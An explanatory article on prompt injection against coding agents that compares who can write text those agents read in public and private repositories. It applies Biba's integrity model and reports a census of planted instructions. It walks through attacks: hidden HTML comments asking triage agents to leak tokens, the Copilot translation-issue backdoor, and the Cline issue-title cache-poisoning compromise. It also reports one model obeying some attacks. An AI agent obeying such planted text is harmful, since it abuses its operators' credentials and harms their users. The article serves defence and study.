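# Who can write what a coding agent reads: private company repositories compared with public open-source projects

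## What does it mean to trust a repository's text?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and acts on it with tools, such as a command line, an editor or an account on the site that hosts the project. Companies and volunteer projects use these agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write code. These tasks require the agent to read text, much of it by people other than whoever set it to work, and a language model may follow instructions that one of them has planted there. In a public open-source project, a stranger with a free account can write some of that text. Far fewer people have access to a company's private project. A trust boundary is a line in a system where software has to check incoming data because the other side is less trusted. How well "private" works as a trust boundary depends on who can write in the project, which is a separate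 question from who can read it.

### Repositories and the agents that work in them

Developers keep software projects in repositories. *About repositories*, a help page of the hosting site GitHub, describes a repository as a place for code, files and each file's revision history. Developers change the files through commits, which record each change with its author and time. Repositories also contain a lot of discussion. An issue is a suggestion, task or question about the project, with a discussion thread underneath (companies often call it a ticket). Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, according to GitHub's glossary. A pull request is a proposed change to the files, which the project's collaborators either reject or merge into the project's own code.

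People without permission to change a project's files usually work in a fork, a separate repository that starts as a copy of the original. According to GitHub's *Forks*, anyone may fork a public repository, and the fork's owner controls access to it. A pull request to a public project can therefore contain text that a stranger wrote in a repository the project does not control. Forking a private repository requires access to it and its owner's permission, and the fork inherits the original's team permissions.

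Each repository also has a visibility setting that determines who can access it. Anyone on the internet can access a public repository, but a private one is open only to the owner, people the owner has shared it with, and certain members of the organisation. Large companies can also make a repository internal, which GitHub's *Manage your repository visibility, rules, and settings* describes as readable by every full member of the enterprise. Internal visibility does not extend to outside collaborators, who are given access to particular repositories without becoming members.

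In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) sort the agents on GitHub into four groups by job. The agents label new issues and spot duplicates, review pull requests, run inside continuous integration (the automated builds and tests that start when somebody submits a change), or write the changes. All of them are coding agents in the broad sense. They commonly hold a token, a credential that lets a program act on GitHub, and those in continuous integration can often use a command line and access the project's secrets. Any account can trigger many of these agents, for example by opening an issue.

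### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its task and the material for the task as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says the model cannot reliably judge how much an instruction should count based on where it came from. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. The University of Texas course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* note that this attacker never logs in, unlike one who types the prompt in a direct injection, because the user delivers the attacker's text to the agent.

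In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, that looked like an ordinary bug report about access keys containing special characters. The raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display to people but which an agent receives if it fetches the raw text. In the comment, the issue's author addressed the project's duplicate-spotting agent, invented a maintenance mode for it and asked it to copy the project's access token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step could leak it. As Nakibly and Babo observe, the maintainer and the agent were reading two different documents. A model may comply with such a request in one run but not in the next.

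In a case like this, the attacker wants the agent's authority. Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user gave the billing file's name as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

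Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, references that each name a file and carry permission to write to it, so that the compiler would write the user's output with only the user's permission. A coding agent is a harder case because it holds its operator's token and reads requests from people who have no such token. The compiler could at least identify which file name came from the user, whereas a model that has read the task and the issue as one stream has no dependable record of who asked for what. The attacker can also be more remote, since Tymshare's user had to run the compiler, but someone writing an issue only has to leave text where an agent will read it.

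How much damage an attack can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch a secret and post it where the attacker can read it, but the theft fails if any one is missing. A single product can supply all three. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison found them in GitHub's own MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to GitHub through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent working in a private repository already has private data, because the source code is private. An agent that reviews a stranger's pull request has to read untrusted content, so the *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* slides advise removing one of the other two parts, either by keeping secrets out of the agent's reach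 or by closing its network access.

The trifecta tests only for data theft, though, so an agent that passes can still do harm. If the agent reads untrusted text and can write to the repository, a planted instruction may lead it to weaken a check or approve a bad change, even if no data leaves the company.

### Readers and writers

GitHub defines all its visibility settings by who can see a repository, so they concern confidentiality, which limits who can read something. The risk of injection depends on integrity, which limits who can write or change it. Researchers working on US military computers in the 1970s found that they needed a separate model for each.

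Work on confidentiality came first. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to give "security" and "compromise" precise mathematical meanings. The resulting Bell-LaPadula model assigns a security level to every subject, such as a running program, and every object, such as a file. A subject may read only objects at or below its own level and write only to objects at or above it, so information can move to higher levels but not to lower ones. A program at Secret cannot read a Top Secret file or copy what it has read into an unclassified one, even if it contains hidden hostile code.

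The same rules let an unclassified program write into a Top Secret file, because doing so reveals no secrets. A private ticket system filled from a public web form works the same way. Strangers can add text to it but can't read it, which is acceptable if confidentiality is the only concern.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, addresses integrity, which means protecting data from improper changes. It gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read the database, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so nearly everyone should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it. A single security level cannot express both requirements. Ray (2018), in course notes from Colorado State University, explains more generally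 why confidentiality and integrity need independent labels. For confidentiality, a program may read only data at or below its own level, and for integrity, only data at or above it. If one label served both purposes, a program could read only data at exactly its own level, and nothing could pass between levels.

A repository's confidentiality and integrity need to be assessed separately. A public project has no confidentiality, but its integrity is high if a single maintainer writes every line and has switched issues off. A private ticket system that takes text from a web form has high confidentiality and low integrity.

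There is some reason to trust a private repository, because restricting who can read it also restricts which accounts can write to it directly. MITRE's report argues that someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to turn saboteur, and it suggests grading people in much the same way for secrecy and integrity. This seems reasonable for one's own employees. But the report grades information by different criteria, and employees forward and paste text they did not write. The report distinguishes direct threats, such as an assault with a knife, from indirect ones, such as poison in food. Stopping an indirect threat requires knowing the "ultimate source and transfer path" of a piece of information each time somebody uses it. The record of who first wrote a text and which systems have copied it since is now called provenance, and a repository's visibility setting does not contain it.

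### The low-water mark

Biba's report offers several integrity policies, and the one that suits agents best is the low-water mark. Every subject and object has an integrity level. When a subject reads an object, its own level becomes the lower of the two:

new level of subject = min(old level of subject, level of object)

After a program reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's, and it may change only objects at or below its own level. MITRE's report proves that in a chain of programs of any length, each reading the file the previous one wrote, the last file can never rank above the first. This is because each program can write only at or below the level of the file it read.

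An agent's run, from the moment it receives a task to the moment it stops, can play the part of the subject. If the task itself counts as one of the items that the run reads, then

I(run) = min I(item), over every item the run has read.

The items need levels as well. In a variant of the policy, a subject that writes to an object pulls the object down to its own level if that is lower. Applied to a ticket or a file with several contributors, this gives

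I(item) = min I(author), over everyone whose words are in it.

Suppose level 2 is for people whom the agent's operator has authorised to instruct it, and level 1 is for everybody else. Dana, a developer on the team that runs the agent, opens a ticket in the company's private repository. She describes a fault in the invoices and pastes in a customer's email complaining about it. Dana is at level 2 and the customer is at level 1, so I(ticket) = min(2, 1) = 1. The agent reads its task from the operator (2), a source file that the team wrote (2) and the ticket (1), so I(run) = min(2, 2, 1) = 1. From then on, Biba's rule allows the agent to draft a reply to the customer but not to change the invoicing code.

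GitHub would show Dana as the ticket's author. A company that graded text by account would put both the ticket and the run at level 2, which is one level too high for the customer's words. If the agent then posts a summary of the ticket under its own account and a second agent reads it the next day, that second run is also at level 1, even though the summary may name neither Dana nor the customer.

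This rule is pessimistic, because most customers' emails contain no instructions for an agent, yet one pasted line lowers the trust level of the whole run. MITRE's report acknowledges that levels only ever fall, that a program can lock itself out of files it needs, and that the only remedy is to restart it. It also acknowledges that the minimum marks only what could have influenced a result, and that a closer analysis of what the program did with its data might refine it. The rule also makes no allowance for human judgement. If Dana had read the email and described the fault in her own words, most people would say that she now vouched for the description, but a company would need an explicit exception to record that. The exception is worth less when she pastes the text, because she may be vouching for something she cannot see, as the maintainers of Gemini CLI could not see the comment in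 their bug report.

The alternatives in the same report have worse problems for this purpose. Strict integrity forbids a program to read anything below its own level, so an agent with full authority could never open Dana's ticket. The ring policy lets a program read anything but leaves it to validate the data itself. That can be sensible for a compiler, whose input has a fixed grammar. A company relies on the same arrangement when it trusts a model to notice and ignore planted instructions, which models do not do dependably. The low-water mark's pessimism is easier to defend for a language model than for the programs Biba had in mind. A company can also learn from it without enforcing it, because one version in the report blocks nothing and only records how far each object's level has sunk.

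### Who counts as an outsider

The example gave level 1 to "everybody else", meaning outsiders. An outsider is anyone whose instructions the agent's operator has not authorised the agent to follow, whether or not they are an employee.

The same words can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on who wrote them and whose agent reads them. In Nakibly and Babo's example, a project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. They class hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. By that test, even a repository's owner can be the attacker. Maintainers write a project's README, its introductory file, but visitors' agents read it, so an owner who plants instructions there is an outsider to those agents. The definition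 by authority is somewhat wider than theirs because it also covers people who mean no harm. An outsider's instruction may be well meant and even correct, but the agent still has no authority to act on it.

Suppose a colleague of Dana's in the analytics department can use her company account to read the payments team's internal repository and open issues in it. If she reports that a total is wrong, the payments team's agent should use that information. Suppose she also asks any agent that handles the issue to give analytics access to the payments database. She may think the request is sensible, but nobody on the payments team has given her the right to make it through their agent, and her own account can't make the change. If the agent makes the change for her, it uses its own permissions to do something she isn't allowed to do, as Hardy's compiler did for its user.

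Biba's levels can express this without treating her as less trustworthy than Dana. In MITRE's report, a level has two parts, a rank and a set of compartments for areas of work such as logistics or budget control. One level is at or below another only if its rank is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments. Dana might be (high, {payments}) and her colleague (high, {analytics}), so neither level is at or below the other. The minimum of two levels is the lower rank with only the compartments they share. A payments run that reads the colleague's issue therefore drops to (high, no compartments) and can no longer change payments code. An analytics run would likewise lose the analytics compartment if it read one of Dana's tickets.

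Conversely, if the payments team has authorised a freelance developer to assign work to its agent, he is not an outsider for that work, even though the company does not employ him.

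## Who can write what an agent reads in a public open-source project?

A stranger with a GitHub account can write in most of the places that a public project's agents read, and a maintainer has to approve the text first in only a few of them. The table describes a GitHub project that accepts issues and pull requests from everyone.

| Surface | Who can write it | Must a maintainer approve it first? | Whose agent reads it |
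|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Anyone with an account | No | The maintainers' triage agent, and their code-writing agent if someone assigns it the issue |
| Comment | Anyone with an account | No | Any of the maintainers' agents that reads the thread |
| Pull request description | Anyone with an account and a fork | No | The maintainers' triage, review and build agents |
| Code in a fork | The fork's owner | No | The maintainers' review agent, once the owner opens a pull request |
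| Merged file | People with write access, or a stranger through a pull request | Yes, for a stranger's change | The maintainers' agents and those of anyone who uses the code |
| README | As for any merged file | Yes, for a stranger's change | Mostly visitors' agents |
| Agent instruction file | As for any merged file, plus a pull request's author in their own branch | Yes for the merged copy, but not always for the copy in a pull request | Agents of maintainers, contributors and visitors |

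Anyone who can read a repository can open an issue in it if the project has issues turned on, according to GitHub's *Creating an issue*. A maintainer can delete the issue, but a triage agent that starts when an issue is opened has usually read it by then.

### Why a fork needs no permission

A stranger with no write access to a project can use a fork to choose files that the project's agent will read. The stranger changes or adds files in the fork and then opens a pull request. GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork* explains that the author of a pull request needs write access to the branch holding the changes, which the stranger has in their own fork. Only merging requires write access to the project itself. A reviewing agent reads the stranger's version of the files before the merge, because its job is to help the maintainers decide whether to accept the changes.

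The maintainers also may not be able to clean up the branch first, because the pull request's author generally decides who else can commit to that branch, according to GitHub's *Allowing changes to a pull request branch created from a fork*.

The secrets an agent can access while it reads the fork depend on how the project starts the agent. Elastic, a search software company, publishes a ready-made workflow in which an agent reviews pull requests from forks. The workflow runs with the main repository's secrets because the review would not work on forks otherwise. Elastic therefore tells projects in *PR Review (Fork)* to use it only on private repositories, or on public ones where they explicitly trust every contributor. It does not set that trust condition for private repositories.

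Agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md deserve extra care because they hold a project's standing instructions for any agent that works on it. Copilot code review, GitHub's own reviewing agent, used to read these files from the base branch, into which the changes would be merged. A stranger's new instructions therefore had no effect on it until a maintainer merged them. In July 2026 GitHub switched it to the head branch, which contains the proposed changes, so that developers could test new instructions before merging them (GitHub, *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements*, 2026). As a result, whoever opens a pull request can also supply instructions to the agent that reviews it. GitHub's documentation illustrates the change with an ordinary feature branch and does not specify whether forks are an exception. The same release also put the reviewer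 behind a firewall by default, which limits where a misled agent could send data but does not prevent a misleading review.

A project can close some of these surfaces. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced in February that maintainers can turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, although other people can still comment on existing ones. In June, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced a similar option for issues. GitHub introduced these controls mainly to save maintainers work, and Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) quotes the company on the "low-quality noise" they face. The controls also keep strangers' text away from agents, but a project that uses them loses bug reports and fixes from the public, which are a large part of the reason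 for being open.

### Counting the planted instructions

Nakibly and Babo measured how often people plant instructions on these surfaces. Their census, completed in November 2026, covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. It includes every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in total. The other 47.6 million or so items come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, and go back to August 2025. Only the archive part includes comments and reviews.

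Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub text for typical attack phrases. After filtering, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from people reporting, discussing or testing prompt injection, which programmers often do. So Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text instead. Their detector extracted HTML comments and discarded the markers that well-known bots leave. This left 4.9 million items with hidden text, or 3.4% of the total.

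Two language models then sorted the hidden text. A fast one flagged 34,448 items as possible instructions to an AI, and a stronger one kept 13,141 of them. In 7,890 of these, or 60%, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own templates, the forms that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. Counting by account would have attributed the project's words to the contributors who opened those items.

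People reviewed all 5,251 remaining items, checking the full item, the repository and, where it mattered, the code. They rejected 2,970, including false positives, owners testing their own agents, and markers that no AI reads. That left 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, about 16 per million items.

Only 43 of the 2,281 findings were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. The largest group, 1,519 findings, came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance through a hidden note claiming a task so that other agents leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an agent writes, often by setting the language of a review, and 345 were defensive, such as an order to leave part of a form for a human to fill in.

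The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the hand-reviewed items as attacks, but the reviewers upheld only 32. They found 11 more among items that the model had labelled as steering, for a total of 43. A second reviewer labelled all 43 attacks and a sample of the other items without seeing the first labels, and the reviewers settled disagreements by discussion. The review could not recover attacks that the models had discarded earlier.

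The figure of one in 3.3 million doesn't measure the risk to a project that runs an agent, because the 142.7 million items include those in projects that run none, where planting instructions would be mostly pointless. Gemini CLI, which runs an agent publicly, received four of the attacks between March and August 2026. Attacks showed no clear trend over the four months of complete data (15, 5, 8 and 4), while projects' notes to their own agents became five times as frequent relative to the number of new items.

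Attackers may start to forge the notes that software reads in a project's public threads. The notes are plain text, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, and they did not examine whether the software checks who posted them.

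### What the attackers wanted, and who they were

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. None were in comments, but this is weak evidence because the archive caught only a small share of GitHub's recent activity. In 24 cases the attacker addressed a particular kind of agent that the project runs: 17 triage agents, five agents in continuous integration and two code reviewers. The other 19 addressed any agent that read the item. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests they had carefully read the project's workflow files. In public projects, these files are visible along with the rest of the code.

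By goal, the attacks divide as follows:

- 19 tried to steal secrets from the agent's surroundings, such as access tokens.
- 16 tried to make the agent do a side job for the attacker. One was a backdoor in a feature request that a game bot had relayed from a user.
- Eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that somebody had already reviewed the issue and that it must pass.

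One account is responsible for 11 of the 16 side jobs. It filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took the task to first star all of the account's repositories and follow the account. Excluding those 11 issues, theft of secrets makes up 19 of the remaining 32 attacks.

GitHub labels each author's association with a repository, such as owner, member, contributor or none. Thirteen of the 43 attacks, including the 11 bait issues, came from the repository owner's account, so a visitor's agent that trusted the "owner" label would have trusted the attacker. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists. The label therefore separates attackers from colleagues quite well for a maintainer protecting the project's own agents.

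The age of an account is much less useful. Nakibly and Babo could check it for 35 attacks, and the median account was 2.8 years old at the time. A rule against accounts younger than a month would have stopped two of them. Some of the accounts may have belonged to security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers favour for proving that an injection worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because such a service can receive a real secret and the victim cannot tell research from a real attack.

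Planted text tends to stay online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Eight had disappeared, seven of them bait issues whose author had removed the repositories. Only one attacked project had deleted the item. Other maintainers had closed theirs, but an agent can still find the text in a closed item.

Maintainer-written files carried far fewer attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories for hidden Unicode characters, invisible formatting and text in the background colour, as well as HTML comments. They found AI-directed text in 107 repositories and attacks in four, but two of the four were copies of the others in renamed repositories. In one attack, a project's lead developer had hidden an encoded order for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. In the other, the README contained instructions for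 coding agents to download and run a whole training sequence without asking their user. A separate scan of 250,000 READMEs in newly created repositories found no attacks. The low counts fit the table, because a stranger can rarely get text into a README without a maintainer's consent, and few maintainers want to attack their own users.

### Would the attacks have worked?

To estimate this, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models without touching any live system. They gave each model short instructions for the kind of agent the attacker was targeting, the issue or pull request as that agent would receive it, and four tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mocks, so a request to run a command was recorded but not executed. Each model received every item twice, once in full and once without HTML comments, for 430 runs.

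Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth model, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. It contacted one attacker's server and printed details of its environment, posted machine details to another attacker's server, and applied labels that attackers had asked for. Seven of those eight attacks targeted triage agents. This is awkward because a small, cheap model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

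When the larger models resisted the attack, they sometimes failed the legitimate task too. Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 full runs and Sonnet in 16. But Haiku and Sonnet often completed the task while pointing out the injection.

No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. The detector for issues and pull requests had looked only in HTML comments, so removing them necessarily removed every attack in the set. The result supports filtering as a defence against these 43 attacks, but the test did not cover text hidden elsewhere. Filtering would also delete the notes that projects write to their own agents.

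The zeros for the four resistant models are also less certain than they look. Each model responded to each item only once, so the results don't capture variation between runs. If the 43 attacks were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 7%, since 0.93^43 is roughly 0.05. The attacks are not really independent, because eleven of them are the same bait issue. Nakibly and Babo also judged multi-step attacks on the first step alone, and their instructions only approximated those of the real projects, some of which may run older models or have better defences.

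A larger gap in the census is that it counts only hidden text. It misses injections written in a visible title or the open body of an issue, and those planted in code, commit messages or agent instruction files. Two of the best-documented attacks on coding agents, one a demonstration and the other a real compromise, used text that the census would have missed. The census also covers only public repositories, so it cannot show whether private ones receive fewer attacks.

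### A backdoor in a translation request

In an August 2025 demonstration, the security company Trail of Bits built a small web application and attacked it through GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which writes code for issues that maintainers assign to it. The company's *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes the attack from both sides.

1. The attacker opened an issue politely asking for Spanish and French versions of the application. GitHub already removed HTML comments before Copilot saw an issue, so the attacker hid the instructions inside the code for an embedded picture, which people could not see on the page but Copilot received.
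2. The maintainer saw a reasonable request and assigned it to Copilot.
3. The hidden text imitated a conversation in which a user gave Copilot extra requirements and Copilot agreed to them. Copilot received the issue between labels marking its title and description, but it could not tell genuine labels from forged ones. One requirement was to run a supposed security script without mentioning it.
4. Copilot downloaded and ran the script. Its firewall allowed the download because the file was on GitHub.
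5. The script changed one address in a lock file, the long list of exact package versions that a project uses. The new address led to a tampered copy of a real translation package. Programmers rarely read lock files closely, and this one had a good reason to change.
6. The maintainer accepted Copilot's pull request, after which the attacker could run commands on the application's server.

The maintainer had full authority and approved the work twice, by assigning the issue and by merging the result. Neither approval covered the hidden text, because the maintainer never saw it. Trail of Bits played both attacker and maintainer and showed a working example without giving a success rate, so the case shows that the route existed but provides little evidence of how reliably it worked.

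GitHub now lists several safeguards for the agent, which it has since renamed Copilot cloud agent. It never shows the agent comments from people without write access, and only people with write access can set the agent to work. By default the agent also checks new packages against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and a human has to review and merge its pull requests. These measures make the attack harder but do not clearly prevent it. The stranger's text was in the issue itself rather than in a comment, and a maintainer had assigned that issue. A malware database would probably not list a copy tampered with that week. GitHub says it filters hidden characters, with HTML comments as its example, but does not mention text inside picture code.

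### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to answer new issues. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue and that it could run shell commands. He compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

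The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. His *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes how an attacker could use an issue's title to reach Cline's release credentials. The workflow copied the title into the agent's prompt, so the title could claim that the agent had to install a helper package first. The package's address began with Cline's own name but pointed to a commit in a stranger's fork, because GitHub serves a fork's commits under the parent project's name. An attacker can therefore also use a fork without opening a pull request. Installing the package ran the attacker's script automatically, so the model had no chance to inspect it. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude complied every time.

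The triage workflow could read the code and write to issues, but it could not publish anything. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker's script could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then plant altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the release credentials, which could also publish ordinary releases. Cline's setup did not use the low-water mark described earlier. If it had, the triage run would have dropped to the stranger's level when it read the issue title, and everything it then put in the cache would have been at that level too. The nightly run would have dropped as well when it loaded those files, and lost its authority to publish.

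Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses GH Archive to reconstruct what happened next. On 28 January an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's automation service forked Cline, and twelve minutes later opened an issue with an injection in the title. After about five minutes, it closed the issue and retitled it "user error". The injection's wording followed Khan's experiments, which he had run in a repository that was still public.

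Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflows within half an hour. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that the program was otherwise identical to the previous release and that OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was small compared with what someone could have done with the same token.

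The evidence linking the January issue to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. The issue's technique and timing fit the theft, and Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February. But the attacker deleted the scripts, and Bargury could not recover them. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious path but did not claim to be certain. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably hunting for bug bounties, which would explain the harmless payload.

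Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. Workflows that handle release credentials no longer use the cache. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes only through GitHub's automation, with a signed record tying each version to its source code. It now tests that an old credential has stopped working before treating it as revoked.

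## Which employees, contractors and other teams can write it in a private company repository?

Strangers have no account that lets them write in a company's private repository, but the company has usually given accounts to many people outside the team that maintains the code. On GitHub, anyone who can read a private repository can also open issues in it, and by default every member of the organisation can read it. GitLab and Azure DevOps, two other code-hosting platforms, let some people write tickets for a project whose code they cannot see.

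### What each role can write

The table lists the usual defaults for a private project, most of which an administrator can change. "Tickets" means GitHub and GitLab issues and Azure DevOps work items.

| Role | Can read the code? | Can open tickets and comment on them? | Can push code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: read | Yes | Yes | No |
| GitHub: write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub: outside collaborator | Only in repositories shared with them | Yes, in the same repositories | Only with the write role |
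| GitLab: Guest | No | Yes | No |
| GitLab: Reporter | Yes | Yes | No |
| GitLab: Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, except to protected branches |
| Azure DevOps: Readers group | Yes | No | No |
| Azure DevOps: Contributors group, free Stakeholder access | No | Yes | No |
| Azure DevOps: Contributors group, paid access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bot or installed app | Depends on its permissions | Depends on its permissions | Depends on its permissions |

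Someone with read access to a GitHub repository can also comment on pull requests and submit reviews, which a triage agent, a reviewing agent or any agent that later looks through the thread can read. GitHub applies a base permission to all members of an organisation, and the default is read access. Unless an administrator lowers it, every member can comment in every private repository the organisation owns. The base permission doesn't apply to outside collaborators, who get a role in each repository separately.

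GitLab's Guests and Azure DevOps's Stakeholders need to report faults or follow progress but do not need the code. They resemble Bell and LaPadula's unclassified program, which may write into a Top Secret file. By contrast, members of the Readers group in Azure DevOps can see the code and the tickets but cannot add to the tickets.

Making a repository internal enlarges the group again. On GitHub, every full member of the enterprise can then open issues in it. On GitLab, everyone who can sign in to the company's GitLab server can access an internal project, except users an administrator has marked as external.

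Private forks let someone with read access supply files as well as discussion. New GitHub organisations don't allow members to fork private or internal repositories, but an administrator can switch this on. Someone with read access can then open a pull request from a fork, as a stranger can in a public project. In an organisation that allows private forks and keeps the default base permission, Elastic's review workflow could therefore read files from any member while having access to the main repository's secrets.

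Bots and apps have roles too. A GitHub app receives a list of permissions when an administrator installs it, and it posts under its own name. GitLab creates a bot user for each project or group access token. The account name identifies the program that posted the text, but the words may come from an employee using a chat tool, another agent, or a customer with no account on the platform. Permission to write issues is enough for a program to put text in front of an agent, though it looks minor beside permission to change code.

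### Why the right to push is a poor count

Suppose Dana's company has 600 members in its GitHub organisation, not counting the owners, who can write to every repository. The payments repository is open to pushes from the nine members of the payments team and from two outside collaborators with the write role, so 11 people can push code. Two more outside collaborators have the read role. With the default base permission, all 600 members and the four collaborators can open an issue that the team's triage agent will read. If an administrator removes the base permission, only 13 people can open an issue, and the same 11 can push.

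The right to push does matter in some cases. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, sees comments only from people who have it. But if Dana assigns the agent an issue that one of the 604 opened, the agent reads what that person wrote in the issue. The filter also hides useful comments. When Dana's colleague in analytics comments that a total is wrong and explains why, the agent doesn't see the explanation unless Dana pastes it into her own comment, and then it looks as if Dana wrote it.

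GitHub's author association label separated attackers from colleagues quite well in Nakibly and Babo's census, but it is less useful in a private repository because almost everyone with access has some association with the repository. GitHub labels organisation members "member" whether or not they can push, so Dana and her analytics colleague get the same label. It labels people invited to a repository "collaborator" whatever the company hired them to do.

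### Contractors

Suppose the payments team's freelancer has a contract to translate the invoice templates into Spanish. He may ask the team's agent to edit a template, test it, or explain how the program loads it. If he asks the agent to change how the program rounds invoice totals, he is an outsider for that request. GitHub's roles can't limit him to the translation task because each role applies to the whole repository. With the write role, he can push a branch that changes the templates or the rounding code.

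A contractor doesn't need a fork to open a pull request, which matters for agents that run in continuous integration. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, but not from those triggered by a pull request from a branch inside the repository. The same setup may therefore give an agent access to secrets when it reads a contractor's text but not when it reads a stranger's.

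A contractor's access can easily outlast the contract. Outside collaborators on GitHub generally sign in with personal accounts and don't have to use the company's single sign-on, the central login that a company switches off when somebody leaves. Their access therefore continues until somebody removes them from each repository. Companies that issue and manage their staff's GitHub accounts avoid this problem. GitLab memberships can expire automatically, but only if an administrator sets a date. A GitHub deploy key, which lets a program read from or push to one repository, also keeps working after the person who created it leaves, because it belongs to the repository.

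Even if the company promptly removes a contractor's access, his issues, comments and commits remain in the repository. An agent searching old tickets for a similar fault may read something he wrote three years ago.

### Other teams

Employees on other teams often have less access to a repository than a contractor does, but more reasons to write in it. They report bugs, request features and explain how their own systems behave. The payments agent may use what they write as information, but not as instructions.

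Some teams have authority over one subject in every repository. For example, a company might let its security team order the replacement of a vulnerable library wherever it is used. Biba's compartments can represent this. Let Dana's level be (high, {payments, libraries}) and the security team's be (high, {libraries}). A payments run that reads the security team's ticket drops to (high, {libraries}), so it can still replace the library but can no longer change the invoicing code. None of the roles in the table makes this distinction, so a company would have to build it into the agent's permissions.

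Other teams also write text that appears under someone else's name. If a platform team maintains the form for new tickets, every ticket includes text that team wrote, no matter who opens it. The same is true of the project templates in the public census.

### What a stolen account is worth

Someone who steals the freelancer's account can read and change whatever he could. If a colleague's agent then reads the thief's text and follows it, the thief may also gain

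permissions of the agent \ permissions of the stolen account

which is everything the agent can do and the account cannot. The thief never signs in as the colleague, so the colleague's strong password and second login step are no obstacle.

An account that can only open tickets may therefore be worth stealing. Companies commonly rank accounts by what they can read or change, which puts a GitLab Guest near the bottom. Subtracting each account's own access from the agent's gives a different ranking, in which the weakest accounts have the most to gain. Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces this gain. If an agent reviewing a change can reach only the project that contains the change, an author who already has full access to that project gains no further data.

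### The Azure DevOps case

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security demonstrated an attack of this kind on Azure DevOps. Organisations there divide their work into projects, each with its own repositories, work items, wiki and pipelines (automated builds and tests), and a person may have access to one project but not to the next. Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets an agent use all of these with the permissions of the person running it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes how the attack ran:

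1. A contributor to one project opened a pull request that looked normal. The description contained an HTML comment with instructions for an agent.
2. Azure DevOps does not display such comments, so a reviewer reading the page saw an ordinary change.
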